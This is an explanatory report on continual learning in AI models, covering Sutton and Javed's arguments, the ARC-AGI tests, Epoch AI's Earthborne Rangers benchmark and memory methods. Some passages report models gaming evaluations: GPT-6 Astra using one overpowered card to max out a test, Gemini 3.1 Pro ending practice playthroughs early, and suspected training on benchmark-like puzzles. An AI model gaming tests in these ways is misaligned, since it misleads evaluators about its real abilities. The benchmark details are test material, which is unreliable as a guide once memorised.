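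In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the two argue that an agent must keep learning. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, and even the two largest AI systems couldn't fully model each other. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, which work best when they fit the part of the world it is currently in. Nobody can prepare it for every part in advance, so it has to learn as it goes. Sutton and Javed call this the big world hypothesis.

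*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* gives a reason the argument may still hold as models grow. It treats the agent as part of the environment it has to learn about, which limits the agent whatever its capacity.

Sutton and Javed also conclude that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what to simulate. When the interviewers pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to notice and correct each mismatch with real roads. He would let the agent build its own simulation and correct it from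 experience.

Models that learn once and then stop are the obvious test of this view. Language models do expert work in many fields with fixed weights, so expertise clearly doesn't require continued weight changes. Sutton nevertheless finds it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns. He does call language models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is 20–25% of intelligence, though he doesn't explain the figure. Javed's position is easier to defend, because he accepts any amount of pretraining and objects only to stopping there.

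The interviewers also objected that models already learn about their users through context and stored memories. Javed accepts that context changes how a model behaves, but thinks its weights must be able to change too. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Sutton says training created a language model's concepts by changing its weights, and that this process shouldn't happen only once.

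The big world hypothesis is a good argument that an agent must keep adapting, but it doesn't show that its weights must change. A frozen model could keep notes on which customers pay late, and its developers could release a new version every few months. Notes should be enough when the job requires new facts that fit concepts the model already has, but they may not be when it requires a concept that was missing from the training data. Success in mathematics is weak evidence on this question because, as Sutton points out, the permitted steps there are known in advance. A job that keeps changing for years would be a better test. If a frozen model with good notes kept improving at it for as long as a person did, that would be evidence against Sutton and Javed's view.

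### Whether forgetting is curable

An agent that keeps changing its weights needs protection against catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". His proposed cure has two parts. The network would learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights would barely move when a new example arrived. It would also keep generating new random units, as in continual backpropagation, and training would show which were useful. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's wider design for an agent, which also includes learned step sizes.

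The earlier two-weight network, where learning fact B damaged fact A by lowering the first weight, shows why he wants both parts. A tiny step size for that weight would protect A, but the network would hardly learn B. If the network gains a new unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$, the unit's output is 0 for A's input, (1, 1), and 1 for B's, (1, 0). Moving the new unit's outgoing weight from 0 to −0.5 while keeping both old weights at 0.5 then corrects the answer to B without changing the answer to A. But few random units would separate the two facts this well, and the network would need a way to determine beforehand which weights to hold fixed.

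Sutton and Javed haven't yet shown that this works in a large network. Sutton said they hope to combine the two parts over the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think the method can be added to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start, so they would need to train a new foundation model. He also expects the new approach to perform worse than current methods at first, and gives this as a reason the large AI companies won't try it. Poor early results would therefore be weak evidence against the method.

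## Working out unfamiliar puzzles in the ARC tests

Sutton and Javed argue that nobody can prepare an agent for everything it will meet. The ARC tests measure how well a system handles one kind of surprise, a small puzzle whose rule it has never seen. They are based on a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaStar's thousands of years of StarCraft practice made it a Grandmaster, but they reveal little about how quickly it would learn a different game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In simplified form,

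$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}},$$

for a system that reaches a required level of skill on each task. Experience here means practice on the task itself. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what the practice examples show. A learner that reaches the same skill with half as much prior knowledge and experience is twice as intelligent by this measure. The full definition expresses these quantities through the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly in general. Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

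### One puzzle in words

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example.

In the first pair, a black grid contains a green square outline, three cells wide, with one black cell inside. In the output, that cell is yellow. Several rules fit, such as "colour any cell that has green on all four sides". In the second pair, the outline is five cells wide, and all nine cells inside turn yellow. Those cells don't touch green on all four sides, so that rule is wrong. The second grid also contains an outline with a gap, and the cells inside it stay black. The rule must be to fill any area that green completely encloses. The test grid has a closed L-shaped outline and an open spiral, so the solver should fill only the L.

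Guessing is very unlikely to work, since a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours allows $10^{100}$ answers. People find such a puzzle easy because they already understand objects and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet tried to equalise prior knowledge between people and AI systems by using only ideas of this kind, which he considered close to innate in people. To equalise experience, he gave every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples.

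### How AI systems overcame the first two versions

Larger language models alone made little progress. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes methods that worked better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with program search, in which software tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

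OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle in the first version. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, using test-time training and many artificial practice puzzles. In December, the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later, four teams passed 85% on hidden puzzles, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

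Some of this skill probably came from large amounts of training data, which Chollet warned can mask how well a system generalises. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which in its reasoning translated the numbers in a grid into the correct ARC colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times.

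Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a much smaller network that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC but only 7% on the second.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player must learn what each action does by trying it, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

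The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that random play would almost never win a level, apart from some easy opening ones. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program less than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

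The score depends on the number of actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the player needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a player finishes four of a game's five levels.

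| Level and weight | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0% |

The game score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.25) / 15$, or about 32%. Without squaring, it would be 43%. The overall result is the average of all the game scores.

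### What a human score of 100% means

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. A game could enter the final set only if at least two of the ten finished every level. This is what the Foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the upper median of the number of actions taken by the people who finished it. If four people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. People who gave up don't affect it. The average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

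The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the designers chose both the games and the baseline to guarantee a high human score. That is a fair objection to the headline but not to the whole comparison, since even 48% was far above what any model could do at launch. The post exaggerates when it describes the score as close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The baseline is a typical successful player, and someone who takes twice as many actions still gets a quarter of the credit.

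### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

Models improved quickly. The table gives their scores on hidden games. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The last column gives any reported scores with the developer's own memory features switched on.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | With developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
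| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the memory features on and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The Foundation had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more actions than people.

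OpenAI had found in July that memory mattered so much because the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The setup also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

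For GPT-6 Astra, the memory features mattered more than how long it reasoned. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the memory features on, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning.

The Foundation now publishes both results. It thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rejects software designed around the test. The version with memory seems the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

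### Programs around the model

Other teams raised scores with scaffolding, software that organises how a model works. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses the program to plan its moves. This method scored 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Claude models. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting or with a stronger model and kept the better result, while the people who set the human baseline had only one attempt. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

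Scaffolding also helps models that run on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open model that ran offline on one graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, and didn't train any weights on the test games.

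The Foundation gives little weight to scores achieved with specialised scaffolding software, because its developers may have built their own understanding of the games into it. Before launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build such software for three games and then tested the software on other games. In one unfamiliar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without scaffolding and 97.1% with software from Duke University. In another, it scored 0% with or without the Duke software.

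### Models without a verified score

ARC Prize calls a score verified only if it comes from official testing on hidden tasks. The near-perfect scores in Zeng and colleagues' experiments don't qualify because they come from the public games. A developer's rules can also prevent verification. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize wouldn't expose its hidden games on those terms, so it published no verified score for the model, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains. Outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

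Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, now has the highest score in the standard setup. Models that developers keep private still lack verified scores, for the same reason Mythos 5 did.

### Whether the puzzles reward human eyesight

People see an ARC game as a coloured picture, while a language model usually receives rows of numbers. A person notices at once that a group of red cells moves as one object, but a model has to infer this from changes in thousands of numbers. The 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* similarly treats the older puzzles as tasks of turning one image into another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3.

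The Foundation replies that the format can't have held Opus 4.6 back, because the model received the same number grids when it scored 0% on a game as when it scored 97.1% on that game. This isn't conclusive, because Duke's software let the model run code on earlier screens, which may have partly substituted for eyesight. GPT-6 Astra's results are better evidence, because it finished nearly every level even though its notes identify moving parts by colour number and coordinates.

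The games favour human assumptions, as one would expect from Dubey and colleagues' disguised video game. The studio could keep only games that at least some people solved, so a game in which human intuition is misleading was less likely to be included. Chollet deliberately chose human-like priors to make the comparison fair. ARC can therefore show whether a system learns quickly in a world that suits people, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the system learns in worlds that don't.

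### Whether developers can train for them

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The history of the first two versions supports this concern. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden games, which are harder and use mostly different rules. The official leaderboard excludes scores from the public games and from specially built software.

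These precautions prevent developers from training on the hidden games, but they could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The Foundation recognises this risk and can only try to discount scores achieved that way.

A more basic problem is that counting actions measures only the experience a player gets during the game. Chollet's formula also counts priors, and a frontier model has trained on trillions of tokens before its first move. The test relies on new rules to make that training less useful. GPT-6 Astra's result therefore shows that a trained model can learn a new game from very little experience, but not that all of its learning, including training, was as efficient as a person's.

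### The price of exploring

An extra key press in a computer game takes almost no effort, so a program that quickly tried hundreds of moves and then won would be useful for many purposes. ARC-AGI-3 would give it almost no credit. Completing a level in ten times the baseline number of moves earns 1%, and official tests stop a model after five times the baseline anyway. The score doesn't count computation, so a system can replace experiments with a great deal of computing, much as EfficientZero rehearsed in its world model.

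The Foundation says it wants to penalise brute force. In its 2025 trial competition, the two best programs searched widely for a winning sequence of actions. The Foundation also treats actions as a stand-in for data, time and risk, because a wrong move outside a game can have serious consequences. This is a good reason to count the actions of a robot, or of a model that books real invoices, but a weaker one for software that can freely restart a simulation.

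GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more, according to published figures. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Learning within one game

The games show that a model with fixed weights can discover rules and build on them. In one game, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code. The model first wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to fight guards and predict how patrols would move. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen. In other games it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

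This is generalisation to new rules within a familiar format. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The accounts department's lease rule is as predictable as the games, but the department also deals with customers, who are unpredictable.

The memory results also concern a single session, in which the model had to keep track of what it had learned a few minutes or hours earlier. *PotARCin* (2026) likewise distinguishes "skill acquisition" from continual learning in the older puzzles, using the term to mean working out one puzzle's rule from its examples. Human testers could attempt each ARC-AGI-3 game only once, so the results can't show how much they would have remembered a month later.

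## Practising one board game in Epoch AI's test

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, and the human testers had only one attempt at it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which models play one much longer game repeatedly, so that any benefit from practice should show in their scores. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and other obstacles, and completes missions. A person needs two to four hours to play through the part used in the test, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

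The researchers wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could get better at. They chose Earthborne Rangers, which is fairly obscure, so models were less likely to have learned good strategies from their training text. The game consists almost entirely of cards with text, so weak vision can't be the main reason for a low score, which some critics suspect it is in the ARC tests. It also requires both planning and tactics, since players build a deck before they start and then have to use it well over many turns.

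Epoch AI treats the game as a stand-in for learning on the job. Such learning also matters for safety, because if a model could pick up unfamiliar skills through practice, tests before its release might miss dangerous abilities it would gain later.

### Ten playthroughs and a folder of notes

A playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25 days in the full game. The player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include missions, rewards and notable events, but has to discover what they are. Under the current rules, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten times, knowing that only the last two playthroughs count, and its result is the better of those two. It can look up cards, read the full rulebook, consult a map and edit a folder of its own notes.

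The notes are essential because a whole playthrough doesn't fit in the model's context. For most models, the record is compacted whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. The weights never change, so a lesson from the third playthrough, such as that a certain route is too dangerous, is available in the ninth only if a summary or a note preserves it. Epoch AI encourages models to take notes as their only means of keeping specific information.

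### No improvement in July

The July report tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over 30 playthroughs each. At the time, only the last 20% of playthroughs counted toward the score. None of the models improved with practice, and all achieved far fewer than the expert's 20 objectives. The expert figure comes from one experienced player looking back on a single recent playthrough.

The models' first scores weren't especially low for beginners. The researchers guessed that new human players would achieve between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, with most near the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored their predecessors, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, only because they started with higher scores.

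Their main tactical weakness was in handling fatigue. In most games, an attack lowers a player's health. In Earthborne Rangers, it removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck has 24 cards. If a player draws one card per round and loses $f$ more to fatigue, a day lasts

$$\text{rounds} \approx \frac{24}{1+f},$$

which matches the published figures.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
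|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models had closed about half of the gap in fatigue between random play and the expert, but only a quarter of the gap in rounds. These fractions differ because, under the formula, each card saved per round adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. An expert spends a few cards dealing with threats before pursuing an objective. The models often went straight for the objective and lost more cards as a result.

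The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the strongest deck might allow twice as high a score as the weakest. Players choose one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types. Depending on the model, between half and all of the practice playthroughs used the same type. Newer models did not try more types, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up some of its practice by ending each day as quickly as it could in playthroughs 21 to 24, the last before scoring began.

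To test whether the models could use good advice, the researchers gave them a guide with all the tips an experienced player could think of. It added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more specific guide, written later that month, recommended a deck and listed the steps to follow, and it had a larger effect. The models could use detailed instructions better than the first result suggested, but they weren't working out such instructions for themselves.

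Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited to what their training had covered. It acknowledged that a different setup might bring out better performance, though code execution and the coding tools Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference in a few quick trials. The finding doesn't extend to practice in general, since ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reported in the same month that agents improved during long runs on 134 varied tasks.

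### Thirteen people play the same game

From mid-July to mid-August 2026, the benchmark's creators tested people on the same version of the game. They recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks, with varying experience of games in general and of this one. Two dropped out early, leaving 13. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for achieving at least 10 objectives and 50% for at least 15.

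Like the models, the human players had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. They could stop sooner if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would count, so nobody could choose a lucky game afterwards. They played through a text interface with much the same information as the models, plus some colour-coding to make it easier to use. The best human score is 21 out of 21.

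These 13 people don't represent the general public, and some already knew part of what they were meant to learn during the test. A player who starts with 18 objectives can gain only three more, so including experienced players may lower the average gain. On the other hand, people who know the makers of a board game test are probably more interested in such games than most.

### A high score and a learning gain

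As in the accounts department, a high score alone doesn't show that practice helped. On 27 July, Epoch AI therefore introduced an "ablated" learning score, which compares full runs with runs that leave out nearly all the practice:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of last two in a long run} - \text{best of two in a short run}.$$

The long run originally had 10 or 18 playthroughs. The short run starts from scratch and has only two, and the model is told that both count.

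People can't start afresh, so the researchers subtracted each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. This may exaggerate human learning. Participants knew that their first playthroughs wouldn't count and may have spent them exploring, whereas a model in a short run has every reason to try for a high score immediately. The researchers think the effect is small, since beginners would score low anyway and the recordings showed people trying in earnest from the start. Scoring the models' long runs the same way, with the first two playthroughs as the baseline, would remove this difference.

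Because the test uses the better of two scores, a model's learning score can also rise if practice makes its play more erratic but no better on average. If results are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. An increase in the standard deviation from one objective to three would therefore add about 1.1 objectives to the learning score.

### The card that broke the game

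In September, GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it without realising its potential. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery a creative way to break the benchmark.

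On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from the reference material. The researchers considered the trick legitimate, and their best human player had used it too, but they wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a player could find "one weird trick". A good argument against the ban is that finding a powerful card and working out how to use it is a form of learning. But the ban also has a practical reason, since practice can't raise the score any further if most attempts end with 21 objectives.

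The ban complicates the comparison with people, because they played while the card was still allowed. Several other frontier models scored about as well without the card as with it. The researchers reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 under the new rule.

Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Astra had already needed fewer actions than people in ARC Prize's much shorter games. Neither result measures how much Astra gains from repeated practice. A model that recognised the card's value while reading the rules would score well from its first playthrough.

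### Gains from practice by the end of the year

The first learning scores, measured that summer, were also close to zero or negative, so the scores changed later than the July report might suggest. A score can be negative if a model's notes fill up with outdated or misleading advice, so that the model plays worse after ten playthroughs than it would have with almost no notes.

By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models gained between two and three. Opus 5.5's gain was nearly a quarter of the total number of objectives, and larger than any model's gain from the first strategy guide in July.

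The smaller gains are less certain. In September the researchers cut their larger experiments from ten runs to five to make room for more experiments. If scores had a standard deviation of two objectives across runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.3. Chance could then explain a gain of two objectives but would be unlikely to explain a gain of five.

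Technical settings also affect scores by similar amounts. In August, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the model's context limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. Comparing long and short runs under the same settings should still measure learning fairly, but the size of the gain may depend on the settings chosen.

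Ou's later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems inconsistent with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, unless that gain didn't carry over to the standard setting. The researchers also planned to test new models in two other settings from September. One allows the powerful card, and the other lets a model direct up to four subagents, which can play practice games at the same time. If Ou takes the human figure from the summer study, "almost as much" may understate how much the models learn compared with people, since the human learning score was probably somewhat inflated and people could use the card.

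The models made these gains with fixed weights, which counts against the idea that a system must change its weights to benefit from practice. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models write better notes and have higher learning scores, which suggests that the notes account for at least part of the gains. Sutton and Javed could reply that notes can cover ten rounds of the same game far more easily than a job that keeps changing for years.

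### The outside audit

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed the original version of EBR-bench on 31 July at Epoch AI's request. It praised the game as "extremely well constructed" and found a software bug, which the researchers fixed in August. It gave no overall verdict, but it thought the benchmark, as a test of continual learning, failed to bring out what models could do.

The auditors pointed out that a model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries made by compaction. They suggested switching off one or both to see what each contributed. Epoch AI replied that models couldn't practically play without them, because compaction occurs several times in every playthrough. It also cited the learning score it had introduced four days before the review. That score can show that practice helped, but not whether the notes or the summaries were responsible.

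The auditors also found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They proposed making models reorganise their notes regularly, scheduling compaction at natural breaks in the game, and warning models before it happens. The researchers declined these changes because they consider keeping good notes and coping with compaction to be part of the skill they are testing. Their version is useful to an employer who wants to know whether a model will keep its notes in order without a reminder, but the auditors' version would be a better test of how much a model can learn with suitable help.

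Another proposal was to use one compaction method for all models. The researchers found this compelling but kept each developer's own method, since customers would normally use it. EBR-bench therefore compares whole products, so a model may score higher because its developer's software produces better summaries.

Finally, the auditors wanted many more playthroughs. The researchers had begun trying 18 playthroughs but stopped in September because the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect. Those results came from models that had learned little even from ten playthroughs, so they can't show where the newer models would level off. Epoch AI accepts that its test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

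## Remembering through context and notes in Continual Learning Bench

A playthrough of Earthborne Rangers was too long to fit in a model's context, so the models in Epoch AI's test had to rely on summaries and notes. Some teaching material is short enough to fit. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. With all of this in its context and no change to its weights, the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

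Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. A model doing bookkeeping might likewise learn more from fifty booked invoices than from the chapter that explains how to book them.

### What people and transformers learn from the same examples

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared learning from context with learning by heart in 530 people and very small transformers. The people saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with another picture in the middle. They picked a digit and then found out whether it was right. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the picture in the ring that matched the one in the middle. A learner could therefore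 discover this rule or memorise which digit belonged to which picture.

Two tests without feedback showed which they had done. One used new pictures, which required the rule, and the other used familiar pictures with no match in the ring, which required memory.

| Training | People, rule test | People, memory test |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| A few pictures shown very often | 17% | 97% |

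The transformers showed the same pattern, scoring near 100% on one test and near the 10% expected from guessing on the other. In the most repetitive training, a single picture made up 92% of trials, so there was little to memorise. When half the training was varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the pictures.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who started with varied pictures learned the rule better than those who started with repetition, and remembered the common pictures equally well. When the training changed, the transformers lost what they had learned first, much like the networks of 1989.

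The researchers also traced how the transformers applied the rule. One attention component attached information about each picture to the digit three steps ahead. A second component located the digit carrying information about the middle picture and copied it as the answer. People seemed to follow similar steps. When they had to move a small window over a blurred screen, those who knew the rule usually went to the matching picture and then to its digit. However, they linked only the pair they needed, while the transformers linked every pair at once.

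### The cost of keeping everything

Linking everything at once takes a lot of memory. For every token in the context, a transformer keeps one list of numbers for finding the token and another for its content. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, and each list holds 1,024 numbers of two bytes each. The storage per token is

$$80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} = 320\ \text{KB}.$$

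Training leaves far less behind per token. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights can hold on average

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075\ \text{bits}.$$

Patel gives both figures in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and puts the difference at 35 million-fold. He uses it to explain why models learn so much faster from context than from training, and why they can't keep adding to their context forever.

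At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months in the accounts department (about 1,000 working hours) would come to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. Llama would need nearly 900 gigabytes to keep them in context, more than six times the size of its weights. It would also need a separate store for every employee or customer with a different history.

The ratio exaggerates how much more information the model has about a token in its context. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The 320 KB is working space, which the model can recompute from the text at any time. That figure also comes from an older design, and Patel mentions several newer methods that reduce the storage.

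People who expect context to replace weight updates hope that it will eventually hold all six months. Patel guesses that by the end of 2027 a model may be able to work alongside someone for a week. He also doubts that keeping everything is desirable, because people who can recall random tables of numbers years later sometimes struggle with abstractions and metaphors. Such people are rare, and a computer would not necessarily share this limitation.

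Models often also use a long context less well than a short one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than customers later use. Competition for attention may contribute. Attention turns relevance scores into shares that add up to 1. If one useful token scores $s$ points higher than $n$ irrelevant ones, its share is

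$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}.$$

If the useful token scores 10 points higher than every other token, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others but only 18% among 100,000. Real models have many attention components and can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply, so the formula shows only why the useful token is harder to pick out in a longer context.

### Summaries, searches and files

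Besides compaction, developers have two common ways to get by with less context. Retrieval keeps material outside the context and searches it for passages relevant to the current task. Memory files are ordinary text files that software loads when a new session starts.

*Agent memory*, an article from the industry group Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), recommends separate rules for compaction and lasting memory, because what a model needs for its next step differs from what it will need next month. It also warns that a mistaken conclusion can remain after the evidence for it is gone. For example, a summary might record that a customer always pays late but leave out the two invoices behind that judgement. A model that reads only the summary can't tell that the judgement was hasty.

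Coding assistants combine these methods. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a personal blog post about OpenAI's Codex, describes a setup in which the user maintains a file of instructions, AGENTS.md, and reviews it every three months. Codex writes its own notes and keeps them for 90 days. The user can also change the instructions for compaction so that summaries preserve facts about how the program is built. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT store short statements about a user and add them to later conversations. With all of these methods, the model can use saved information only once it is back in the context.

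### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods make a model better at a job. The researchers built six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden structure that a model could learn only from experience. A long sequence of existing test questions would not have been suitable, because solving one may not help with the next. Asawa (2026) gives the example of competition mathematics in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark. Two or three specialists reviewed each of the six sequences for realism and for whether early tasks taught something useful for later ones.

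| Job | Tasks | What there is to learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Accurate map of occupied frequencies |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | Correct fixes in few steps |
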